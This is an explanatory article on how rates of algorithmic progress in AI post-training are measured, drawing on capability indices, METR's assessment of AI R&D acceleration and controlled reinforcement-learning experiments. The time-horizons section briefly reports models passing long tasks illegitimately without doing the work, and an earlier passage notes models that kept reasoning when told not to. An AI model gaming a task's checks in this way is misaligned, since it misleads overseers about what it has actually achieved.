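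Measuring a rate of progress requires gains from at least two dates. Suppose a 2024 recipe gives a 9x gain over an ordinary model, and a recipe from 18 months later gives 27x over the same model. The recipe has improved 3x in 18 months, or about 2.1x a year. If the later recipe also gives 9x, the rate of progress is zero, even though both comparisons show a large gain. Davidson and colleagues proposed tracking the best available gain over time. They expected some techniques, such as submitting the most common answer, to give a largely one-time gain, and others to keep improving.

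Capability scores suggest that reasoning training produced more than a one-time jump. In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist points out that the ECI scores of OpenAI's models began rising about twice as fast in 2024, and that those of Anthropic's models did the same in late 2025, well after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A one-time gain would have made scores jump and then return to their old pace. Steadily improving training recipes could explain the faster pace, but so could rapid growth in reinforcement learning compute.

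Separating these would require later pairs with the same base model and the same amount of reinforcement learning compute, so that only the recipe changes. Testers would also have to give both models the same token budget. Public models rarely meet even the first condition. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) looked for matched reasoning and ordinary models from four companies and found no separate ordinary version of GPT-5.1. R1 and the thinking version of Qwen3 kept reasoning even when told not to, so the study had to compare them with other models from the same families.

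Later pairs would need harder benchmarks as well. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* now lists a top score of 96.3%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 95.3%. The difference is about two questions, but with a slope of 1.1 it would count as a gain of 1.7x.

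## Trend lines across many models

Comparing two models measures only one step of progress, so estimating a rate requires comparing many models over several years. No benchmark stays useful that long. GPT-2 would score 0% on FrontierMath, and o3 would get almost everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, so neither test can measure how far apart the two models are. Researchers therefore combine many benchmarks into one scale and fit trend lines to the best scores. These trends include all the gains from post-training, but also those from better base models, more compute and longer answers.

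### How ECI puts models and benchmarks on one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They start from the S-shaped curve in the saturation example and give each benchmark its own slope. The predicted score of model m on benchmark b is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b × (C_m − D_b))),

where C_m is the model's ability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is its slope. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope is steep if the questions are all about equally hard, because a small rise in ability then takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them.

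Models that have taken both an old and a new test link the two. Suppose both tests have a slope of 1 and the old one has a difficulty of 0. Model A scores 50% on the old test, so its ability is 0. Model B scores 88% on it, so its ability is about 2. B also scores 27% on the new test, so that test's difficulty must be about 3. Model C has taken only the new test and scores 73%, so its ability is about 4. A and C are therefore about 4 units apart, although they have no test in common. In practice the new test's slope is also unknown, so at least two models need to have taken both tests.

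Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty would not change any predicted score, and neither would stretching the scale and flattening the slopes to match. To settle on one solution, they gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65.

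ECI rescales these numbers so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150, which makes one original unit worth about 24 points. Epoch AI has since changed the calculation. Barry explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new version gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models.

### What the index inherits from its benchmarks

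Saturation is less of a problem for such an index than for a single benchmark. WinoGrande no longer separates the best models, but it still helps to place older ones, and harder tests separate the best. The index is least reliable for the newest benchmarks, whose difficulty is uncertain because most models score close to zero on them. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated that difficulty.

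Contamination still affects the index. If leaked questions raise a model's score from 50% to 60% on a benchmark with a slope of 1, the model appears to have gained 0.4 units of ability on that benchmark alone, or almost nine months of progress at the average pace. If the benchmark is one of five with equal influence, the apparent overall gain is about 0.08 units, or two months. Combining benchmarks dilutes an isolated leak, but it does not help if newer models have seen more of every benchmark.

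Ho and colleagues looked for signs that companies train for particular tests. Using only benchmarks from 2024 or later, they calculated models' abilities from the benchmarks that AI companies had reported in their own publications, then from other benchmarks. Abilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to two or three months of progress. Dividing the benchmarks at random often produced differences about as large, so this result is not good evidence of targeting. Nor is it good evidence against targeting, because a company can train for a type of task without reporting a score on the benchmark that contains it.

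The choice of benchmarks matters because the index describes each model with one number. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted at locating photographs on GeoBench. Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Adding programming benchmarks would therefore raise Claude relative to Gemini, even if neither model changed. Splitting one programming benchmark into two would have a similar effect, because each half would count as much as the whole did before. The overall trend is less sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Repeatedly dropping randomly chosen benchmarks gave a median rate of improvement of 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 on the full set.

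### From the index to algorithmic progress

To turn ability into compute, Ho and colleagues use a second equation,

C_m = k × ln(F_m) + b_m,

where F_m is the model's training compute and k measures how much ability extra compute adds. The last term, b_m, is the part of the model's ability that its compute does not explain, which they treat as the quality of its algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

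The estimate of k comes from families of models that used the same recipe at different sizes, so that differences in algorithms would not affect it. Only three families, with four models each, had enough data. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so the central estimate is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6x a year. The result depends heavily on which family is used to estimate k.

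| Family used to estimate k | k | Fall in required compute per year (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5x (2–10x) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4x (1–10x) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20x (7–50x) |

Ho and colleagues could not explain why the LLaMA 3.1 estimate was so different. Estimating k from all models with known compute instead gave 2.7x a year. Newer models in that larger sample tend to have more compute and better algorithms, so some of the algorithmic progress gets credited to compute. A regression on compute and release date together gave about 20x. Total progress was probably faster than the 3x historical baseline for pretraining, but the intervals overlap.

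The 6x includes post-training because the benchmark scores come from finished models, but it does not isolate better post-training recipes. Compute estimates for these models mostly cover pretraining, so extra reinforcement learning compute and longer answers also raise b. The equation also keeps k constant over time, which would be wrong if new algorithms give a larger advantage at larger scale, as the transformer did.

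### The acceleration after April 2024

Ho and colleagues also fitted two joined straight lines to the best scores, estimating the join from the data. The bend came in April 2024, when progress rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Epoch AI found the same break on ECI, where growth went from about 8 to about 15.5 points a year. Growth in METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can complete, sped up by 40% in October 2024.

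A bend in a fitted line is weak evidence of acceleration by itself. When Ho and colleagues ran their procedure on simulated data with perfectly steady progress, it found an acceleration 38% of the time on average. The fitted break also comes before OpenAI presented o1 in September 2024, so either the true break came some months later than the fitted one, or progress had started to speed up before reasoning models arrived.

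In a stricter test in April 2026, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the scores available up to a certain date, checked how well each predicted the next six months, and repeated this with later dates. On three of four measures (ECI, time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks), accelerating curves predicted better than a single straight line. The best predictions came from fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. In Epoch AI's later figures, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the test supports an acceleration but does not establish its exact shape.

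The fourth measure was WeirdML V2, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems. A single straight line predicted its scores best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies have not focused their reinforcement learning on such restricted conditions. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration might go undetected.

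The three measures that sped up mostly test mathematics and programming. Answers in these fields can be checked automatically, which suits the fields to reinforcement learning and also makes their benchmarks cheap to run on many models. A trend line needs tests that cover several years of releases, so the available data come mostly from the fields where reinforcement learning should help most. The average across all useful work may have accelerated less.

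### The 16x to 60x estimate

MIRI's December 2025 analysis avoided estimating k. It combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which at the time averaged ten benchmarks. For each score threshold (5 points, 10 points and so on), it listed the models that reached the threshold with less compute than any earlier model had, then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their compute over time. If the first model to reach 30 points used 10²⁵ FLOP and the most efficient one a year later used 10²⁴, the line would fall by one order of magnitude a year, which is a 10x gain in efficiency.

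The slopes ranged from 0.32 to 4.48 orders of magnitude a year, or about 2x to 30,000x. The median was 1.21, or 16x a year. An average that gave more weight to thresholds with better data was 1.76, or 57x, which the author rounds to 60x. With only the most reliable compute estimates, the median was 13x and the weighted average was 47x. The author's overall estimate was 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

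Two of Alibaba's models serve as a check. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute, a rate of at least 40x a year. But the two base models were already close in ability, though they were tested on different benchmarks from the finished models, so much of the saving seems to have come before post-training. The newer model also reasons at length, and it generated so many more tokens that it cost more to run despite its smaller size.

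Such reasoning models affect the whole estimate because they appear only in the later part of the data and are run at their highest reasoning effort. The method therefore counts compute they spend on answers as a saving in training. Most of the training figures also leave out post-training compute. The author expects post-training compute to be under 10% of pretraining compute for nearly all the models, which would hardly change the result, though Grok 4 is among the exceptions.

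Later models may also have been trained more on the kinds of task in the index, or on more leaked questions. Distillation also makes small models appear to need less compute than they do, because their totals leave out the larger model's compute. The author argues that distillation should count, since anyone trying to reach a known level of ability can use existing models. That is reasonable for predicting how much compute others will need to catch up, but it makes the result a weaker measure of how good the training recipe is.

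The method is also sensitive to a few unusual models. Because it selects the lowest compute figures, a single underestimate can set the trend. Errors in the data for two models pushed early versions of the result to about 200x. There is a similar effect when the first model to reach a score used far more compute than it needed. Grok 3 was the first in the data to reach 45 points, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached that level about a week later with far less compute, but algorithms did not improve by an order of magnitude in that week. GPT-4 is the first model in the data to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20 points, probably because the data omits weaker models that used less compute and passed the lowest of these scores earlier.

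A critic argued that Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model were driving the result. Removing both still gave 16x for the median and 44x for the weighted average, and the critic withdrew the claim. The lower figure is therefore fairly robust to excluding these two models, while the higher one is less so. Ho and colleagues had tried much the same method on ECI's predecessor and got a median of about 10x, with results from 2x to 400x. They considered the method unreliable. In their example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute, which would be a gain of about 240 million times if extrapolated over a year.

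### Catching up and moving ahead

Catch-up progress is how quickly the compute needed to reach a known level of ability falls, while frontier progress is how much better the best model would become if compute stayed fixed. Followers have the advantage of knowing that the goal is achievable. Some of the leader's methods have usually become public, and followers can also train on the outputs of models that have already reached the goal. A company trying to build the most capable model has no stronger model to learn from, except any it has kept private.

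The equation for k allows a rough comparison of the two. At k = 0.168, a 60x gain every year would add 0.168 × ln(60), or 0.69 units of ability a year, even if compute did not grow. That equals the frontier's entire measured growth rate since April 2024, even though compute also increased greatly over that period. So either 60x is too high for the frontier or compute adds less ability than this value of k implies. At LLaMA 3.1's value of 0.12, the same 60x would add only 0.49 units a year, and compute growth of about 5x a year would account for the rest. Twelve Llama models are too few to decide between these possibilities.

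Forecasts of what AI companies could do with a fixed stock of chips should use the rate of frontier progress, while forecasts of how soon smaller developers could reproduce today's best models should use the catch-up rate. The figure in the MIRI analysis was meant for the second kind of forecast and is misleading when people use it for the first.

### Separate trends for OpenAI and Anthropic

The company with the best score can change from year to year, so the industry's trend can bend when only one company speeds up. nostalgebraist interprets the separate accelerations of OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025 this way. After OpenAI sped up, its models held the lead, and the industry's trend followed OpenAI's until Anthropic caught up. Although each company's pace roughly doubled, the industry's did not double twice, which would have made the frontier move about four times as fast as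 before 2024.

Anthropic's later break has several possible explanations. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did. The similar size of the two breaks fits this explanation, and nobody proposed AI coding agents as the cause of the first, because agents were not good enough in 2024. But Anthropic had already released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so the explanation is more plausible if Anthropic greatly expanded its reinforcement learning in late 2025 than if it first adopted the method then.

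Anthropic's earlier pace is a further difficulty. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the model Claude Mythos Preview, gives Anthropic's own figures for its index, AECI, which show growth rising from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the break is placed at Claude Opus 4.5. The 15.5 figure is about the same as the industry's ECI growth after its 2024 acceleration, so by its own index Anthropic may already have been moving at the faster pace before it sped up again. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two indices use different benchmarks. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online guide, describes Anthropic's version as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, although the two indices agreed closely on the older models in Kaplan's comparison.

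A larger model is another possible cause. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, points out that Mythos Preview was a single data point and might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not keep up. AECI rose by about 8 points in the two months between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which had previously taken about six months. Moving the break from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 raises the estimated acceleration from 1.86x to 4.28x, because the steeper line then covers only those two months, so the estimate is not a reliable measure of a company's pace.

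Anthropic's unreleased models make it less likely that its progress jumped once at Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Someone looking only at public models could still argue for a one-time jump. Including the newest of the unreleased models raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7x to 1.9x.

The third explanation is that AI is helping Anthropic's researchers work faster. This is compatible with the reinforcement learning explanation, because AI assistance could be why the company found better recipes or built training environments sooner. In that case the gain would still be algorithmic progress, and the disagreement would be about its cause.

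### METR's review of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside check on these explanations. METR's staff spent eleven weeks on it, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimated AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9.

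When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the measured acceleration would come from an error in the starting point. Saturation adds to the uncertainty, because scores are nearing the maximum even on Anthropic's internal benchmarks.

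According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. So nostalgebraist could be right about what started Anthropic's break, and METR about what has kept it going. A single straight line fitted to everything after October 2025 cannot show this change in cause.

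Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress among the material METR saw but could not describe. Mowshowitz quotes METR as saying that it also saw measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, with the training compute used in each. At least one company therefore has much of the information needed to measure post-training progress but has not published it.

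Google DeepMind found no comparable acceleration. In October 2026, as Decrypt reported, it said its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. This is some evidence that AI-written code does not automatically speed up progress. But the companies use different indices and may use AI differently, so DeepMind's result doesn't contradict METR's findings about Anthropic.

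OpenAI's loss began falling much faster in February 2026, but the trend in its capability scores did not change to match. A researcher who wants to date an improvement in post-training gets different answers depending on the company and the measure.

### Time horizons

Unlike ECI, METR's time horizon has a natural unit. METR measures how long people take to complete a set of mostly software tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A rise from one hour to two is easier to interpret than a rise of five index points. But time horizons are not fully independent evidence of the 2024 acceleration. Ho and colleagues found that their ability scores alone explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizons, so the two measures probably reflect many of the same improvements.

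METR's original tasks are no longer adequate for measuring the strongest models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Few tasks are that long, and for many of them METR had to guess how long a person would need. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* adds that reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks over eight hours to be illegitimate, because models had found ways to pass without doing the work properly.

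In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Their update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that one of these tasks required models to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results suggest that the trend for checkable software tasks does not fully apply to work that requires judgement.

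The growth rate of time horizons is less sensitive than the horizons to errors in the human completion times, at least on METR's original tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in those times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimated, every model's horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. The growth rate would change if the errors differed between short and long tasks, for example because METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

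*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, horizons calculated from ECI were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap may come from the calculation, which extends METR's trend to task lengths with little reliable data, and part may arise because companies' internal work includes tasks that nobody could complete. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than the extrapolated trend between June and October 2026. A growth rate that is consistent across every reanalysis of the same benchmark can therefore still be wrong for the work that companies give their models.

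## Controlled experiments on training recipes

Researchers can separate the effect of better recipes from the other causes of a rising trend line by training models themselves. They apply different reinforcement learning methods to the same base model, using the same training problems, and record the compute each run needs to reach a given score on the same test. The compute-equivalent gain is then the ratio of two amounts of compute that were measured rather than estimated.

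### Fitting a curve to a training run

In the largest public study of this kind, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems, minus 1,000 that they kept for testing. Every 100 training steps, the model attempted each test problem 16 times. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the average pass rate R:

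R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where C is the compute used so far and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, the pass rate that the curve approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

To test the formula, Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and predicted the next 50,000. The real scores closely followed the prediction. A power law, the usual form in pretraining, gave a ceiling of 100% for the same run, while the S-shaped curve gave 64.5%, close to where the run levelled off. Across three repeats of a shorter run, the fitted ceilings varied by at most 1.5 points either way, so the researchers treat differences of less than 2 points as noise.

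Few academic groups can afford runs this long. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* warns that a fitted ceiling is unreliable unless the run has begun to level off. Most of its own runs, on small models that play chess, stopped well before that, so it fits a straight line to the early part of the curve instead of estimating a ceiling.

### Higher ceilings and faster training

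A better recipe can raise the performance ceiling, A, or reach the same ceiling sooner. Khatri and colleagues found an example of the second in PipelineRL, which sends new parameters, as soon as they are ready, to the chips that generate rollouts. Its ceiling was about the same as that of the usual method, which alternates between generating and training, but it approached the ceiling much faster because the chips spent less time idle. Part of this gain would disappear if the researchers counted FLOP instead of GPU-hours, since an idle chip does no calculation.

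Numerical precision appeared to change the ceiling itself. The software that generates rollouts and the software that trains on them assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, which disturbs the updates. Computing the model's last layer in 32-bit precision reduced the mismatch and raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%.

But this gain depended on the rest of the recipe. Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then reversed one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. All the variants, including the one without the precision fix, had ceilings within the 2-point margin and differed mainly in speed. Adding up the gains from the separate experiments would therefore count some of the same improvement several times.

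*A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) makes the same distinction. It expects data, the quality of the answer checker and the length of the context to affect the ceiling, and the loss function and sampling to affect speed. Khatri and colleagues' results only partly agree, because in their early experiments a different loss function raised the ceiling considerably. The primer also gives a scaling law from Tan and colleagues,

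log L = E(N) − k(N) × log C,

where L is the error and N the size of the model. This law has no ceiling at all, since each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by the same factor. Two researchers who fitted different formulas to the same short run could disagree about whether a new method had raised its ceiling.

### Why crossing curves have no single multiplier

Rearranging the S-shaped formula gives the compute a method needs to make a fraction g of its total possible gain:

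C = C_mid × (g / (1 − g))^(1/B).

If two methods share the same R₀, A and B, the ratio of the compute they need to reach a given score is the ratio of their C_mid values, whatever the score. A single number, such as "twice as efficient", then fully describes the improvement. If B differs, the ratio changes with the score, and if A differs, one method can reach scores that the other can't reach with any amount of compute.

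Khatri and colleagues' fits for two batch sizes (the number of rollouts in each update) show how large this effect can be. At a batch size of 768, the ceiling is 61.0%, C_mid is 2,542 GPU-hours and B is 1.92. At 2,048, the ceiling is 64.5%, C_mid is 10,909 GPU-hours and B is 1.70. The table shows what these curves imply if both runs start from an assumed pass rate of 30%.

| Target pass rate | GPU-hours, batch size 768 | GPU-hours, batch size 2,048 | Gain from the larger batch |
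|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,500 | 13,200 | 0.26x |
| 60% | 14,900 | 33,300 | 0.45x |
| 60.9% | 50,400 | 38,600 | 1.3x |
| 62% | never | 48,900 | no finite value |

The larger batch needs almost four times as many GPU-hours to reach a target of 50%, but the smaller batch never reaches 62%. The curves cross at about 38,000 GPU-hours, so a laboratory that stopped its experiments at 16,000 would choose the smaller batch. The crossing point is also uncertain, because raising the smaller batch's ceiling by 1.5 points, which is within the variation between repeated runs, moves it to about 55,000 GPU-hours.

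Longer answers have a similar effect. When Khatri and colleagues raised the limit on answer length from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, the ceiling rose from 61.0% to 64.5%, but C_mid more than quadrupled. An annual rate of progress based on such changes would depend on the score at which researchers compared the methods.

### PPO and GRPO

Batch size also affects whether PPO or GRPO, the two best-known reinforcement learning algorithms, works better. Early systems for learning from human preferences used PPO, which trains a second network, called a critic, to estimate how well an attempt is going. Comparing the actual reward with this estimate makes each update depend less on luck. GRPO has no critic and compares several attempts at the same problem with one another. Most open projects have switched to GRPO since DeepSeek released R1.

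*To Critic or Not to Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026), from the data company Scale AI, compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs on simulated control tasks, mathematics problems and command-line tasks of up to 64 turns. In each comparison, both methods started from the same model and used the same number of attempts per update. The researchers also varied how heavily PPO relied on its critic. PPO generally led at the smallest batch sizes, and GRPO caught up as batches grew.

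| Task | Version of PPO | Batch size at which GRPO catches up |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum, 5 actions | Heavy reliance on critic | Ahead at 4 |
| Balancing a pendulum, 200 actions | Heavy reliance on critic | 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah (simulated running), 200 actions | Light reliance on critic | Still behind at 65,536 |
| Mathematics, 3-billion-parameter model | Heavy reliance on critic | 1,024 |
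| Command-line work, 4-billion-parameter model | Light reliance on critic | Level by 2,048 |

A critic reduces random noise but adds errors of its own. A larger batch also reduces noise, by averaging over more attempts, but it doesn't add those errors. The critic therefore becomes less useful as batches grow, and a version of PPO that relies heavily on it loses its lead over GRPO first. Longer tasks are noisier, so GRPO needs larger batches to catch up with PPO on them.

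The comparison between PPO and GRPO also depends on the compute budget. At small budgets, PPO's critic reduced the number of rollouts enough to offset the compute used to train it. At large budgets, GRPO could match PPO with less training compute. Someone measuring progress from PPO to GRPO could therefore find a loss, no change or a gain, depending on the conditions. The evidence is weakest for command-line tasks, where Wei and colleagues ran each setting only once.

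*Learning Without Critics?* reports a similar effect of task length. In classic control tasks, PPO beat every method without a critic except on short tasks such as CartPole, which involves balancing a pole on a cart. Larger batches also have a drawback, because beyond a certain size training starts to waste samples. *Critical Batch Size for LLM Policy Optimization*, by Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, studies this threshold. In their analysis, noise depends on the number of problems, the number of attempts at each and how much the developer reuses old rollouts, so the best batch size is unlikely to be the same for every recipe.

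### How to spend a fixed budget

Two researchers can run the same algorithm with the same total compute and still get different results, because they divide the compute differently. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, write the total number of rollouts as

problems per update × attempts per problem × number of updates.

The researchers varied these numbers in about 120,000 GPU-hours of experiments on three models. Runs with few attempts per problem improved quickly but levelled off early. The best number of attempts rose with the compute budget, then stopped rising. In one set of experiments it stopped at 512, although the researchers tried up to 2,048. Khatri and colleagues had found that the number of attempts made almost no difference, but they tried only 8 to 32 and kept the batch size fixed.

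Settings affect any comparison of old and new recipes, because the developers of an old recipe chose them for the compute budgets of their time. If a researcher reruns the old recipe with ten times the compute and the original 16 attempts per problem, its performance may level off early, making the new recipe look better than it is. But if the researcher chooses new settings using later knowledge, the old recipe gets credit for progress that came after it.

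Small experiments can sometimes predict good settings for larger ones. For *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained agents on two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. They found the best batch sizes and learning rates for runs of up to 10¹⁶ FLOP and extrapolated to 10¹⁷. In Starpilot, the predicted settings gave an average score of 32.0, compared with 32.3 for the best settings they found by searching. For every tenfold increase in compute, the best batch size grew by a factor of about 2.5 in Starpilot and about 1.8 in Craftax.

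The average game score was hard to extrapolate, so Zheng and colleagues used Elo ratings. Every pair of agents played the same set of levels, and the higher score on each level counted as a win. The best rating in Starpilot rose by about 241 points for every tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, a new recipe that added 73 points at equal compute would match the effect of doubling compute. Results in Craftax were less regular, because the best model size sometimes fell as compute grew. The researchers argue that a reinforcement learning environment need not have a scaling law.

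Wilhelm and Kao studied a wider choice, how to divide a fixed budget among a larger model, more rollouts, more updates and a more expensive grader. The best division depended on all four and on which outcome they measured. For three of the reward systems, a second model judged the reasoning best after a medium number of updates, while accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks was highest after the largest number. But the differences in accuracy were small. The best runs under five reward systems scored between 69.8% and 71.4% on 500 questions, with a standard error of about 2 points. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the best division varies than it is for any particular division.

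### Random seeds and evaluation settings

The same model can get different scores depending on how it is evaluated. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) tested nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, changing one part of the evaluation at a time. These parts included the random seed, which determines the chance choices a model makes when it generates an answer, temperature, which controls how random those choices are, and top-p, which excludes the least likely tokens.

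| What changed | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Random seed | Up to 15 points on the 2024 AIME, 13 on the 2023 AMC |
| Temperature | Up to 15 points |
| Top-p | Up to 8 points |
| Computer cluster | Up to 8 points on the 2024 AIME |
| Testing software | Usually 1–2 points, but 4.5 for one model |

Leaving out the chat format also consistently lowered the scores of models trained with it, and a short output limit cut off answers. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on small benchmarks. The AMC, another mathematics contest, has 40 questions in this version, so each question is worth 2.5 points.

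They then retested published models under one setup. Ten of these came from reinforcement learning on small models that had learned to reason from R1's answers. Only one, DeepScaleR, showed a robust improvement across benchmarks. It scored 37.0% on the 2024 AIME and 30.3% on the 2025 AIME, while its starting model scored 28.7% and 22.3%. The three Open-RS models, whose developers had reported gains of 10–15 points on several tests, gained between 0.2 and 2.6 points on the 2024 AIME in the retest. Two other models gained 3.3 and 7.6 points on the 2024 AIME, but only 1.7 and 4.7 on the 2025 AIME. Two more, called L1, did not improve in accuracy, which is unsurprising because they had been trained mainly to give shorter answers.

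The test may be somewhat too strict, because Hochlehnert and colleagues compare average gains with the spread of single runs, and an average of ten runs varies much less than a single run. STILL-3, which they count as showing no significant improvement, scored 6 points above its starting model on the 2024 AIME, or about 2.6 standard errors if only the seeds vary. The exam has only 30 questions, so the gain is still weak evidence of how the model would do on other problems.

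Reinforcement learning was more effective on models that had not already learned from R1. It raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% to as much as 79.4%, although Alibaba's post-trained version scored 82.9%. Another model, Open Reasoner Zero, beat Alibaba's post-trained version of its base model on five of six benchmarks. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so the retest shows how unreliable the published gains of that period were but doesn't measure how good later recipes are.

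### Baselines that scored too low

A new method can also look good because researchers made a mistake with the old one. The standard pipeline fine-tunes a model on worked examples, then applies reinforcement learning. Several groups reported that mixing the two stages worked better. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) traced many of these results to two bugs in widely used training software.

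To save memory, training programs divide each batch into smaller parts and add up the corrections each part makes to the model. In one configuration of DeepSpeed, a popular software library, a bug dating from September 2024 let only the first part's corrections reach the model. A second bug gave each part equal weight even when some contained far more text than others. Fixing both raised the average score after fine-tuning from 48.3% to 54.0%, and the DeepSpeed bug accounted for most of the difference. The mixed methods ran on other software, so the DeepSpeed bug had lowered only the scores of the methods they were compared with.

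With the bugs fixed, the standard pipeline averaged 57.0% on mathematics with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with a reported 53.2% for the best mixed method. With Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 22.2 points. The exact margins are uncertain because most scores for the mixed methods come from their own papers, and Limozin and colleagues got lower results than published when they tried to reproduce two of them. On science and general knowledge, one mixed method still led, 62.5% to 59.9%.

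Poorly chosen settings can do as much damage as a bug. One of the mixed-method papers used a learning rate ten times lower for its baseline. Limozin and colleagues gained 5.5 points by using the other papers' settings.

A baseline can also be too low because of how researchers test it. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning and found that most reported much lower scores for the starting model than its developer or independent testers had. In several cases, the trained model scored below the correctly tested starting model. Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers and did not retest the trained models, which might also have scored higher under better test conditions. Their audit therefore shows that the claimed gains lacked good evidence, but it doesn't show that the methods had no effect.

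### Why small experiments may miss progress at the frontier

A careful experiment can establish how efficient one method is relative to another, for a particular model, set of problems and range of compute. A compute-equivalent gain is meant to measure this relative efficiency, which evidence from released models can only approximate. The results are hard to apply to the largest companies, because nearly all the language-model experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and most trained on mathematics. The experiments also tested only published methods, while the companies keep many of theirs secret.

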